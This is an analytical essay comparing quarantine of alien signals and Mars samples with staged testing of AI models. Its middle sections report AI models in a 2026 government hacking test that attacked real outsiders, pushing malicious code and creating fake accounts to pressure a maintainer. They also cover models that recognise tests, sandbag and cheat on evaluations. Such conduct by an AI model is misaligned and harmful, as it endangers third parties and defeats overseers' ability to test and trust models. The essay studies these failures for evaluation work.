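Yudkowsky's most disputed claim is that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. The blogger titotal devoted an essay to testing it. Critics replied that many laws of motion fit three frames, that Newton's is much simpler to write down than Einstein's, and that the superintelligence would also have to work out that it was looking through a camera at a fruit on a planet. The size of the effect supports the critics, because over a fall of one metre the two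 theories differ by roughly a billionth of a metre, about a million times too small for a webcam to detect. Defenders answered that a picture holds far more data than anyone needs to write down the laws of physics, and that real pictures are full of background detail. Yudkowsky had also claimed only that the superintelligence would be considering Einstein's theory, not that it would prefer it to Newton's.

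The dispute is partly about what an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power could infer, which is a poor guide to any machine that people could build or receive. Human decoders have had more modest results. Admirers of the story have posted files of numbers for one another to explain, and they solved one so quickly that *Challenge* followed it with a much harder one. It helped that the easier file used the format in which ordinary computers store decimal numbers. A European spacecraft orbiting Mars also transmitted a mock alien message composed by an artist. Gizmodo's *Father-Daughter Duo Cracks Coded ‘Alien’ Signal From Mars* reports that a father and daughter took a year to decode it, and that people still disagree about what it means.

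The humans in *That Alien Message* also need more than deduction to get out. They first persuade the senders to connect them to a network. A narrow channel therefore protects the keepers as long as they keep it narrow, though the program learns more about them through it than they probably realise.

The width of the channel matters less for AI models. An alien program might arrive with no information about human beings, and would have to learn about them from whatever its keepers typed. A language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including accounts of how people persuade one another and how companies test AI systems.

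### Quarantine for rocks from the Moon and Mars

Space agencies have tried to isolate things from space, but never anything that could try to persuade the people guarding it. Carrigan modeled his proposed quarantine for signals on the one NASA set up for the first Moon landing. NASA could not rule out that astronauts or rocks would bring back lunar microbes, so it built a special laboratory in Houston and kept the returning crew in isolation until 21 days after they had left the Moon.

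In *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?*, the historian Dagomar Degroot (2023) used NASA's records to show how badly the Apollo quarantine worked. The Apollo 11 capsule vented air on its return, and the crew opened the hatch in the Pacific Ocean, so any lunar microbes could have reached the sea before the quarantine began. In the laboratory, sealed glove boxes and sterilising equipment cracked or leaked. Two dozen workers came into contact with lunar material and had to go into quarantine. These failures did no harm because nothing lives on the Moon, and the public remembered the quarantine as a success.

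Some of the breaches were equipment failures, but NASA chose to open the hatch. It could have kept the capsule sealed until it was inside the laboratory, at some risk to the three men in it, but it put their safety first. Hippke and Learned are right that guards have sympathies, and these can weaken a quarantine even when the thing inside is lunar dust, which has no intelligence and can't offer anyone a bargain.

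For samples from Mars, where past or present life is more plausible, scientists have proposed a much stricter standard. In 2012 an expert group of the European Science Foundation recommended that the chance of releasing a single unsterilised particle 10 nanometres across, which is smaller than any known virus, or larger should be below one in a million. If that limit applied to each mission, the chance of any release across 10,000 missions would be at most about 1 percent.

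No agency has yet had to meet this standard. NASA's Perseverance rover has been filling sample tubes on Mars since 2021, but in January 2026 the US Congress withdrew its support for the existing plan to fetch them. China intends to launch a sample-return mission, Tianwen-3, around 2028.

Engineers can aim for a chance of escape as low as one in a million because they can measure what they are trying to contain. They know how large the particles are, they can test a filter with harmless dust, and they can break seals on purpose to see what gets through. They can also sterilise part of a sample before anyone handles it outside containment. Nobody knows what it would mean to sterilise a program and keep it useful, or how to measure the chance that an unknown program will persuade a tired guard to release it. The closest equivalent to the dust test is watching what existing AI models do when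 they have a way out.

### What happened when a test had internet access

When Hippke and Learned's paper appeared, Schneier (2018) wrote in *Malware from Space* that "we're more likely to be enslaved by malicious AIs". Nothing like that has happened, but in 2026 AI models acted against outsiders during tests.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking exercise that July. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), seven models made 122 attempts to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, in a simulated network. AISI had sealed the models off from the rest of its systems. But it wanted to find out the most that they could do, so it had switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking and given the models access to the open internet. Internet access let them download tools, and a human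 attacker would have it too.

In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated public software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

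AISI stresses that no model escaped from its test environment. The models used a connection AISI had given them, and nobody was watching the runs live. The actions began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of the 28th. AISI stopped every run within about an hour of the alert.

The runs were also less separate than they looked. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two guards makes the pair look much safer than one, but this assumes that the failures are independent, and here one failure made others easier.

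A mistake in the task partly explains the model's behaviour. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the instructions ruled out the intended route, which made it very hard and perhaps impossible to succeed within the rules. But AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs where the model had everything it needed to solve the task properly. Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", meaning that the model had not reliably acted as its developers intended.

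Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online. Anthropic identified one of these incidents, from January 2026, only after it came across the relevant records in August. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

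In Hippke and Learned's story, a highly intelligent alien program tries to persuade its guards to release it. In these cases no model had to persuade anyone, because one organisation had left the connection open on purpose and another mistakenly believed that it was closed. Keepers of an alien program would be wise to worry at least as much about its network connections as about its ability to persuade.

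### What the replays showed

During the incident, Mythos 5 described the real people it attacked as simulated, so it might have attacked them only because it took them for part of the exercise. To find out how much this mattered, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident from just before the model submitted its malicious code. They edited the summary of past actions that a model works from on long tasks, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model continue. A simulator with no internet access supplied the results of its actions, so nobody was at risk.

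They also asked the model directly about the maintainer. With about four additions to the summary, it acknowledged more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. But it still attacked in every replay they observed, even with 16 additions. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Five of the six other models compared also frequently attacked in circumstances where they acknowledged, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. A model's answers to questions are therefore weak evidence of what it will do with a connection.

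Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 similar simulated scenarios and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
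| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, possibly because Anthropic fixed the problem. But they were also much more likely to recognise the scenarios as tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from that. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of its runs its reasoning correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

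When they stopped short of an attack, most of the newer models reasoned mainly that it would be harmful or outside the task, but Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often where attacking was easier, which makes its score of zero less reassuring. The obstacles also show that ordinary barriers stopped some attacks, even if they would not stop a superintelligence.

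Testers who isolate a model completely cannot see what it would do with real connections. They can simulate the connections, but the model may notice. AISI had allowed internet access to make its test realistic. It now requires a specific reason to do so, and it is building finer controls and live monitoring. In October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Meeting that requirement will probably make tests less realistic.

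### From a test to a product

Isolation suits a test because a test can end. The testers can set a fixed period, stop early if something goes wrong, and accept a less useful model in the meantime, because they lose little by cutting a connection for a month.

A product is different, because people often buy AI models for what they can do while connected. A programming assistant has to change files and fetch other people's code. An assistant that books travel needs access to its user's messages and money. Cutting these connections makes the product safer but stops it from doing its job. Some products need much less access. A model that translates documents can run on a computer with no network, although people will still act on its translations.

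A product also runs for longer, and in many copies. Suppose a developer could meet the Mars standard for every copy of its model, so that each copy had a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing something seriously harmful. With ten million copies running at once, the developer should still expect ten such failures a year.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of a failure. Hippke and Learned consider a release that nobody can undo, so even one is too many. The failures in AISI's test were serious but manageable. The maintainer rejected the code, AISI stopped the runs, and GitHub, the website that hosts the project, helped remove what the models had left behind. For such failures, developers can limit each connection instead of cutting them all. They can cap what a model may spend, restrict the sites it can reach, require a person to approve changes that are hard to reverse,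 and watch its activity as it happens. AISI took three days to notice the problem, then stopped its models within an hour.

The receivers of an alien program would reach the same point if their month on the Moon went well. Doctors would want to consult the library, and engineers would want it connected to their design software. The receivers would have learned little from the month about how the program would behave in a hospital.

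## Staged decoding and staged testing

After a good month on the Moon, the receivers need not choose between leaving the program in its box and connecting it to a hospital. They could go forward in smaller steps, and they could have begun much lower down, before running anything. Staged decoding means working through a message in steps of rising risk and deciding after each one whether to go on. Three things define a stage:

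- what people expect to learn from it
- what new risk they take
- what result would make them stop

People are most likely to leave out the last of these. The receivers on the Moon learned that the program could converse and design a battery, and they accepted the risk of whatever it might do through one text channel. But nobody had decided beforehand what would make them switch it off for good. An excellent battery then counts in the program's favour, and so does a poor one, because it makes the program look harmless. A test can delay the next stage but not prevent it if every possible result leads there.

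### A ladder for an alien message

Hippke and Learned, Turchin, and McConnell each describe some of the steps between receiving a message and running it. None of them lists every step along with the result that should stop the process there, so the stopping results below are a reconstruction.

| Stage | What the receivers learn | New risk | A result that should stop the work | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
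| Print pictures on paper | What the senders choose to show | What the pictures lead people to do | Pictures of how to make something dangerous | Hippke and Learned |
| Read plain text | What the senders claim and offer | Panic, persuasion, harmful recipes | An offer that depends on haste | Hippke and Learned |
| Study large diagrams on an isolated computer | What the senders want people to build | Flaws in the viewing software; someone may build the thing | A part whose purpose nobody can explain | Hippke and Learned; Turchin for the blueprint of a computer |
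| Read code without running it | Some of what the code would do | More people know how to run it | Code that rewrites itself in ways nobody can follow | Turchin |
| Run fragments | Whether the readers have understood those pieces | Output that people act on | Output that differs from the readers' prediction | Reconstruction |
| Run the whole program in isolation | How it behaves in a box | Escape, persuasion, trade | Any attempt to gain more access | Carrigan; Hippke and Learned, who expect isolation to fail |

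Even the lowest stage needs some care, because software has to turn the signal into dots before anyone can print them. Leech points out that attackers cannot get into a properly built program through its data, and a program that only prints dots is short enough to check. Once it has been checked, harm can come only through the people who look at the picture. In Piers Anthony's novel *Macroscope*, which readers discussed under McConnell's essay, a signal destroys the mind of anyone clever enough to follow it, but nobody knows of a picture that does this to human beings.

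The ordinary meaning of a message is a more realistic worry. Hippke and Learned imagine a message announcing that its senders will make the Sun explode tomorrow, which could cause panic whether or not it was true. Turchin's example is a text that recommends quickly compressing ten kilograms of plutonium as a new source of energy, with consequences for the whole planet. People could follow that recipe without running any alien code. The ladder ranks stages by how much the message controls what happens next, which only roughly matches how dangerous they are.

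According to NBC News Clone's *Keeping watch for interstellar viruses*, a rewritten copy of a 2003 Space.com report, Carrigan thought people could handle a message of under a hundred kilobytes, repeating every ten seconds or so, without many precautions. But length is a poor guide, since McConnell's simulation of a planetary system would fit into the same hundred kilobytes, and Leech allowed only 800 bytes for a virus that spreads and then destroys its host.

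Carrigan's better point, which Centauri Dreams quotes from his 2006 paper, is that a message can easily be so large that its underlying intent "would not be apparent". He also wanted people to understand a message's motive before reading too much of it. This is hard because the message is nearly all the evidence they have about the motive.

The parts may also arrive in an inconvenient order. McConnell thinks receivers are very unlikely to catch a transmission at its beginning and read it in one pass. They might record the program months before the language lesson that explains it. If the signal repeats, they can wait and start with the simpler parts, but they have to choose to wait when they already have the program on their disks.

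Turchin proposes rules that would let people read the code in a message but not follow its instructions, run its programs or build any mechanism it describes. He expects scientists to go on learning what they can about the senders. A programmer who commented on McConnell's essay doubted that people could get far with alien software, having often struggled to maintain code that colleagues had recently written. Another reader replied that people regularly work out what malicious software does without its source code, even when its authors have tried to prevent this.

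Running fragments would let the readers check their understanding. Before running a piece of code, they write down what they expect it to produce. If they think it calculates planetary orbits, the output should obey the law of gravitation. If it doesn't, they have misread code they were willing to run, and they should go back to reading. A correct prediction supports only their understanding of that fragment. Fragments that are harmless separately can still be harmful together, as in a virus, which consists mostly of ordinary operations such as opening a file, copying data and sending it to another machine.

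Michael Garrett told Cooper that one might study a whole download under quarantine, with no outside network connections, but he thought there would probably always be a risk that someone would connect it. In Gizmodo's *Is SETI at risk of downloading a malicious virus from outer space?*, Siemion says that human cultures build trust in small steps over decades and centuries, and that it might take many thousands of years before people felt comfortable using alien technology.

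That comparison depends on an exchange. Two cultures that trade for a century each see how the other behaves when a deal goes wrong. The receivers of a one-way message could study it for a thousand years and understand it far better, but they would see no new behavior from its senders.

### *His Master's Voice*

Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice* (1968) shows how acting on a small part of a message can have large consequences. Scientists on a secret American project study a neutrino signal from the direction of Canis Minor. They understand very little of it, but conclude that part of it is a mathematical description of an object, perhaps a molecule or a genome. According to Gizmodo's summary, they use the description to make two strange substances, a sticky liquid and a solid that looks like a slab of red meat. They then learn that the liquid can make an atomic explosion happen somewhere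 else. Such a weapon would make deterrence impossible, and many of the scientists come to believe that the senders intended the liquid to be used that way.

The narrator, a mathematician named Hogarth, secretly runs further experiments with a colleague. They find that the explosion becomes harder to place as the distance grows, which makes the effect useless as a weapon. Nobody in the novel finds out what the signal was for.

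The size of a fragment doesn't limit what it can do, though the scientists probably thought they were being cautious by using only a fragment. They had learned how to make the liquid but not what it did, so they needed a second series of staged tests for it, starting with tiny amounts. They also hadn't specified a result that would make them stop. Hogarth kept his discovery quiet because he feared what the government would do with it, but by then the substance already existed.

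But if the scientists had stopped for good at the first alarming result, he would not have run his later experiments, and they would have gone on believing that they had received a weapon. A stopping rule therefore also needs to state what further evidence would allow the work to resume and who may collect it.

The 1995 film *Species*, which Cooper also discusses, has the opposite pattern. Astronomers receive instructions for making limitless fuel, which make the senders seem friendly. The senders also supply alien DNA and directions for combining it with human DNA, and the resulting hybrid goes on a killing spree. Senders who want people to reach the last stage have a reason to make the earlier stages go well, so good results so far should not by themselves make the receivers less careful about the next stage.

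### The rule for releasing Mars samples

Planetary scientists have thought carefully about how to sequence tests on something that may be alive and dangerous. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), which maintains international guidelines on carrying life between planets, has a framework for assessing samples from Mars. The working group that developed it set out to judge whether samples could harm the Earth, but concluded that predicting what a living thing will do in a new environment is practically impossible, even for species from Earth. It therefore turned to the narrower question of whether scientists can rule out the presence of Martian life in the samples.

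The framework starts from the hypothesis that the samples contain Martian life, and scientists then look for evidence against it. In ordinary research they would start from the opposite hypothesis and demand strong evidence before announcing a discovery. The choice matters most when results are unclear, because under COSPAR's rule the samples then stay in containment. If scientists cannot exclude life, the work goes into a "hold and critical review" before anyone decides on the next step. The working group left open how sure scientists must be to exclude life.

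McDonnell, Teece and colleagues (2026), in *Mars sample return campaign*, describe a more detailed protocol that a NASA and European Space Agency team developed between 2023 and 2024:

1. Measure how much the material varies within and between sample tubes, and use this to decide how many small portions to test.
2. Compare the organic molecules in those portions with what chemistry produces in the absence of life.
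3. If anything suggests life, find out whether it is ancient or recent, and whether it came from Mars or from Earth.

The comparison in step 2 works because life on Earth links a fairly small set of building blocks into long chains, whereas lifeless chemistry produces a more varied mixture. The comparison assumes little about Martian life beyond its being based on carbon and using a distinct set of building blocks. The National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) had warned that life there might function and reproduce in ways outside human experience. The method requires scientists to know what lifeless Martian chemistry looks like, and *The Abiotic Background as a Central Component of a Sample Safety Assessment* (2025) lists this among the subjects that need more research.

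McDonnell and colleagues accept that no practical series of tests can rule out extraterrestrial microbes, so any decision to release samples will rest on a statistical judgement. Samples with traces of ancient life but no sign of living organisms could be released. A genetic sequence that matches nothing in the databases might have to be treated as hazardous until someone shows otherwise.

The team did not consider trying to grow a sample a reliable test for life, because many living microbes from Earth's soils will not grow in a laboratory. If nothing grows, the sample could be dead, or its microbes could need different food.

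The receivers of a message could change the question as COSPAR did. They cannot tell in general whether a message is harmful, but they can ask whether anything in it needs to be run. If they can print all of it and account for every part, they can treat it as pictures and text, though they would still have to watch for recipes. A block of apparent noise would be harder to judge, since it could be compressed photographs, a program or real noise, and they have no equivalent of lifeless chemistry to compare it with.

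Developers of AI models cannot change the question in this way. A rock with nothing alive in it is just as interesting to a geologist, but a model is useful only if it does something. Developers therefore have to ask what the model will do in a new environment, the question COSPAR's working group gave up on.

### Testing a model before each new use

AI developers can also work in stages, giving the model more users or more connections to other systems at each stage. During training, they save copies of the model at intervals and test them. They learn from the tests roughly when an ability or habit appeared, and if it is one they don't want, they can go back to an earlier copy.

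Internal use comes next, when the company's own staff give the model real work. This can be risky because the model may now read and change the company's code, including the software that will train and monitor its successors. In a limited release, selected outsiders use the model for things the staff never thought of. In a general release, anyone can use it, including people who want to misuse it. While the model runs on the company's computers, the company can return to an earlier stage by cutting off access. It loses that option if it publishes the model's parameters.

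A low score on a test at any of these stages has the same weakness as the empty dish. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the effort they make to bring it out. They can improve the instructions, give the model software tools and more time, remove its training to refuse, or train it briefly on similar tasks. They can also let it try more than once. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts at breaking into a system looks weak, but its chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is

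1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 percent

Someone who wants to break in, and can tell when it has worked, will care about the 92 percent.

Elicitation can itself be dangerous, as AISI found when it removed filters and allowed internet access in its July 2026 hacking test. It also never shows that testers have found the limit of what a model can do. A later user may find a better set of tools, so developers may need to retest a model after release even if they have not changed it.

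### What ten clean tests are worth

Suppose developers believe there is a 10 percent chance that a model has some seriously harmful tendency. They have ten tests. If the tendency exists, each test has a 30 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others, and the tests never raise a false alarm. A harmful model then passes all ten with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8 percent. If the model does pass all ten, the chance that it is harmful falls to

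0.1 × 0.7¹⁰ / (0.1 × 0.7¹⁰ + 0.9) ≈ 0.3 percent

So a set of mediocre tests can provide a good deal of reassurance. But a harmful model that recognised every test and behaved well until it was over would be certain to pass all ten, just as a harmless model would. The chance of harm would then still be 10 percent, however many tests the model passed.

Real cases probably lie somewhere between these.

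| Assumption about harmful models | Chance of harm after ten clean tests | After any number |
|---|---|---|
| Each test has its own 30 percent chance of exposing them | 0.3% | Approaches 0 |
| One in ten recognises every test | 1.4% | 1.1% or more |
| Half recognise every test | 5.4% | 5.3% or more |
| Every test exposes the same 30 percent of them | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| All recognise every test | 10% | 10% |

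The fourth row involves no deception, but the ten tests are so similar that a model that passes one will pass them all, so together they are worth no more than one test. In the second row, the developers have almost reached the limit after ten tests, and another hundred would lower the figure only from 1.4 to 1.1 percent. They would do better to put the effort into finding out whether the model can recognise tests, or into making tests that it cannot tell from ordinary work.

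Developers may also want to know how often a model fails, which calls for a different calculation. If it fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives a simple rule:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After *n* clean runs, the developers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After a thousand clean runs, that limit is 0.3 percent, so a model that handles a million tasks a day could still fail up to 3,000 times a day. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, the developers would need about three million clean runs.

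The rule assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the model's actual use. A thousand repetitions of one scenario provide very little evidence about the model's behavior in others. The rule also fails if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

### Models that do less than they can

*On Protocols for Activities Following Discovery of an ETI Probe* (stevewatson.info, 2026) argues that an intelligent machine can easily pretend to be unintelligent, while the reverse is impossible. An alien probe that acted stupid could observe people without having to answer them, and could exploit any security they relaxed as a result. The essay adds that the probe's makers would expect people to suspect this, would expect people to know they expected it, and so on, so it recommends rules that remain sensible however many rounds of second-guessing take place. One rule that meets this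 standard is never to loosen isolation because the probe performs poorly.

An AI model is sandbagging when it deliberately underperforms on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at AISI and elsewhere, examined how well people can detect this. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform under certain conditions. Another team could not reliably tell which ones were sandbagging. Studying the models' answers failed because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model well. Reading their internal activity was more promising, but the first team had trained models to behave in ways that could mislead that method too.

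Training was the most effective form of elicitation. Training on a single correct demonstration was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance. Training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. This matters less if the developers mainly want to know what the model can do, because the higher score is the better estimate in either case. The method needs a correct answer, which will be difficult to supply on tasks where the model is better than its testers.

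Researchers had trained these models to underperform. Training might also produce the same habit unintentionally. Suppose a model can complete 16 percent of a set of coding tasks but completes only 10 percent when the instructions describe the work as safety research.

Anyone who saw only the second result would conclude that the model could do 10 percent of the tasks. The gap is also small enough to miss by chance. A tester would need about 490 independent items under each description to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 10 and 16 percent at the usual significance level. Staff who use the model every day may notice such a drop before a test detects it, so it makes sense to treat internal use as a stage of testing and make someone responsible for collecting what people notice.

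### Scores that cheating inflates

Cheating distorts results in the other direction by making a model look better at a task than it is. If a model cheats in half its runs and always passes when it cheats, a 60 percent pass rate may include honest successes in only 10 percent of runs. A company that released the model because of that pass rate would disappoint its customers. Testers can also easily miss rare cheating. If a model cheats in 1 percent of its runs, there is a 37 percent chance that 100 independent runs will contain no cheating.

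### Tests that models outgrow

Tests can mislead even if the model performs as well as it can, because they may be too easy. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and reached about an hour.

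Even at that rate, the length grows about 3.3 times in a year, so testers have to keep preparing longer tasks. Long tasks are expensive to prepare. To time three skilled people on each of 100 tasks that take 20 hours, testers would have to pay for 6,000 hours of work, about three years of one person's working time.

A test on which models already score close to 100 percent can no longer measure how much better the next model is. Developers who decide a year in advance which test results would make them stop should therefore prepare tests for a much more capable model than the one they have. Otherwise a model may pass the level at which they meant to stop before they have a test that can detect it.

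## The case for running it, and for waiting

Not running an alien program avoids any harm it could do, but also gives up any benefit. Cooper thinks people have much more to gain than to lose from alien messages. He compares the risk to crossing a road, which people do many times a day without much thought. But people know roughly how often pedestrians get hit, and one accident doesn't kill everyone else. To decide whether to run an alien program, receivers need to consider how likely it is to be hostile, what it might offer, and how they would fare without it.

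### What a friendly sender might offer

Carl Sagan hoped for an Encyclopaedia Galactica, which would contain everything a civilization knew and perhaps describe the technologies and cultures of many worlds. He presented the idea in his 1980 television series *Cosmos*. In James Gunn's novel *The Listeners* (1972), which Sagan named as an inspiration for *Contact*, people receive something like it from the star Capella. The senders have died out, but their automatic transmitters still broadcast all they learned. Michael Garrett suggested to Cooper that a civilization might instead send a language model, which would give people "huge insight into their world".

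It is less clear why any civilization would broadcast. *SETI and Altruism* (Gilster and Cooper, 2020) considers motives such as spreading knowledge, converting others to a religion, or leaving some trace before dying out. Gilster calls the encyclopedia a "gorgeous dream" but admits that it is a bit of a strain to think of reasons for a society to broadcast. Any of these motives might lead some civilization to do so, but there is no reason to expect them in most.

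Well-meaning aliens would also make their help easy to accept. Hippke and Learned advise humanity to send plain text, and aliens who had reasoned the same way would describe their medicine in plain text too, so people could read it without running anything. Receivers should therefore read what they can first, and be more wary of a message that contains nothing they can use without running it. The senders of such a message could still mean well, since McConnell expects well-meaning senders to use programs to save space.

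### The machine in *Contact*

In Sagan's novel *Contact* (1985), a signal from the direction of Vega, 26 light years away, contains instructions for a machine, and nobody knows what it is for or how it works. Some people fear that it is a weapon or the work of the devil. The characters discuss the risk and decide, in Turchin's summary, that aliens could find simpler ways to destroy life on Earth. They build the machine, and it carries a small crew across the galaxy to meet the aliens and brings the crew home.

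The argument that hostile aliens would have simpler ways to harm us is good if they can travel. Anyone who can send a heavy object 26 light years at high speed could ruin the Earth without sending us instructions for a machine. The argument is much weaker if the aliens cannot make the journey, because a message may then be their only weapon. Hippke and Learned point out that sending a malicious message takes fewer resources than sending a fleet of battleships. The argument also assumes that hostile aliens would only want to destroy life on Earth. Aliens who wanted a new transmitter here, or a base ready for ships already on their way, would need a working machine on Earth. A machine could also do harm that its designers never intended.

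### Destroying a message or reading it

Hippke and Learned write in their abstract that complex messages "would need to be destroyed in the risk averse case". Yet in their last sentence they strongly encourage people to read any message that arrives. They also argue that people cannot read a complex message without running code, so they are in effect encouraging people to run at least some of it.

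The two statements are consistent because the first is conditional. Suppose that a message has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe with cost *C*, and otherwise brings a benefit *B*. On average, running it is worthwhile if

(1 − *p*)*B* > *pC*

Someone who is completely averse to risk thinks no benefit could make up for extinction, which amounts to making *C* infinite. Any *p* above zero is then too high. Hippke and Learned hold that *p* is never zero for a complex message, so this person has to destroy the message. Hippke and Learned would take the risk themselves, because they believe that *p* is very small and that *B* is very large, partly since people might gain a lot by joining a galactic network.

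But destroying a message has risks too, because it might have contained something that would have prevented extinction. People who care only about avoiding extinction therefore have to compare the probability that the message would cause extinction with the probability that it would prevent it, and they can't tell which is higher from an infinite *C*. People could also keep the message and not run it yet, but Hippke and Learned write as if the only choices were to destroy it or take the risk.

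### Turchin's rescue calculation

Turchin supposes that 99 percent of civilizations at humanity's stage die out, so people have a 1 percent chance of surviving without help. If they receive a program that has a 50 percent chance of saving them and otherwise kills them, running it raises their chance of survival from 1 percent to 50 percent. He imagines the friendly senders as "space effective altruists" who know that most young civilizations destroy themselves and want to prevent it.

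The general rule is to run the program only if this gives a better chance of a good outcome than every alternative, including waiting. If the only alternative is never to run it, Turchin's program gives these results:

| Chance of survival without the program | Chance with it | Effect of running it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | Survival becomes 50 times as likely |
| 10% | 50% | Survival becomes 5 times as likely |
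| 50% | 50% | None |
| 90% | 50% | The risk of extinction rises from 10% to 50% |

The program is equally dangerous in every row, so the decision depends as much on humanity's prospects as on the aliens. A reader commenting on *Could a single alien message destroy us* doubts that people should refuse to read a message with only a 10 percent chance of being unfriendly when AI already threatens their existence. If a friendly message would certainly save humanity, the rule supports reading this one when humanity's chance of surviving without it is below 90 percent.

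Turchin's example leaves out programs that make no difference to anyone's survival. Let *r* be the chance that the program rescues people, *h* the chance that it destroys them, and *s* their chance of survival if it does neither. Running it gives them a chance of

*r* + (1 − *r* − *h*)*s*

This is higher than *s* only if

*r* / (*r* + *h*) > *s*

The chance that the program does nothing cancels out. A program with a 96 percent chance of doing nothing, a 3 percent chance of rescue and a 1 percent chance of destruction is worth running if *s* is below 75 percent.

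### Estimates that the senders can influence

Nobody has good figures for *r*, *h* or *s*. Turchin reports that the astronomer Alan Penny accepts that listening for signals may be dangerous but sees no reason to stop, because nobody can determine the probability of harm. That reasoning is weak, because an unknown probability shouldn't be treated as zero. The risk of an alien message is also especially hard to judge because some of the evidence comes from the senders.

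Bait is designed to make *r* look high. Friendly and hostile senders would both promise help, so a promise is hardly evidence at all, and even an impressive demonstration can be evidence of hostility. Suppose that half of all such programs are friendly. Suppose also that 60 percent of friendly programs and 90 percent of hostile ones come with a convincing demonstration, because hostile senders take more trouble over it. If the receivers see a convincing demonstration, the chance that their program is friendly is

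0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 40 percent

The demonstration would probably raise their confidence when it should lower it. The figures are invented, and the starting figure of one half may be too high if most signals are hostile programs.

Senders can also make *s* look low. Turchin imagines a warning that experiments with a certain particle could destroy the planet. A true warning might save everyone, but he notes that it could also be a trick to deprive humanity of a technology. A message that announced an approaching disaster and offered a program as the only protection would distort both estimates. Receivers could protect themselves by writing down their estimate of *s* before decoding the offer and changing it only for evidence they could check themselves.

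Turchin adds that discovering an attack would be evidence about *s*. Attacks by signal work best if young civilizations keep appearing but seldom spread across space, and the most plausible reason is that most die out. People who found such an attack should therefore be more pessimistic about their own future, so they would have less to lose by running the program. But they could draw this conclusion only if they knew the message was an attack, and then they could hardly expect the program to save them.

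### What waiting is worth

Running the program may be irreversible, but a program stored on a disk can still be run next year. Receivers should therefore compare running it now with deciding later, when they may have better tools for inspecting it.

Suppose again that the program is equally likely to save the receivers or destroy them. If they wait 20 years, there is a 5 percent chance that some other catastrophe kills them first. By then they will have tools that can tell a friendly program from a hostile one 90 percent of the time. They will run the program if the tools say it is friendly, and otherwise leave it alone and have a 20 percent chance of surviving without it. Their overall chance of survival is

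0.95 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 52.25 percent

This compares with 50 percent if they run the program now and 19 percent if they never run it. Someone who considered only those two options would run it immediately, but waiting is slightly better.

Waiting is worthwhile here only because the tools improve. Without better tools, the receivers' best option after 20 years would still be to run the program, with a 47.5 percent chance of survival. They should also run it now if the risk of another catastrophe during the wait is above about 9 percent, or if the new tools would be right less than about 85 percent of the time. The receivers would struggle to know whether the tools were that reliable, because they would have no other alien programs to test them on.

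The calculation also leaves out people who die during the wait. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so 200 million could die if a cure arrived 20 years late. Since there is an even chance that running the program now would bring the cure, waiting would lead to an average of 100 million deaths, or 1.25 percent of the people now alive. That is more than half of the 2.25 percentage points that waiting adds to their chance of survival, if future generations aren't counted.

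### An alien AI as a last resort

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that an alien program could be a last resort for people about to lose control of their own AI. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* restates the argument. People should normally avoid alien signals, but this changes if they expect to build a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that would turn everything within its reach into paperclips. If the aliens also lost control of their AI, running it makes things no worse, because people were doomed anyway. If the aliens made their AI do what they wanted, it might save humanity from extinction.

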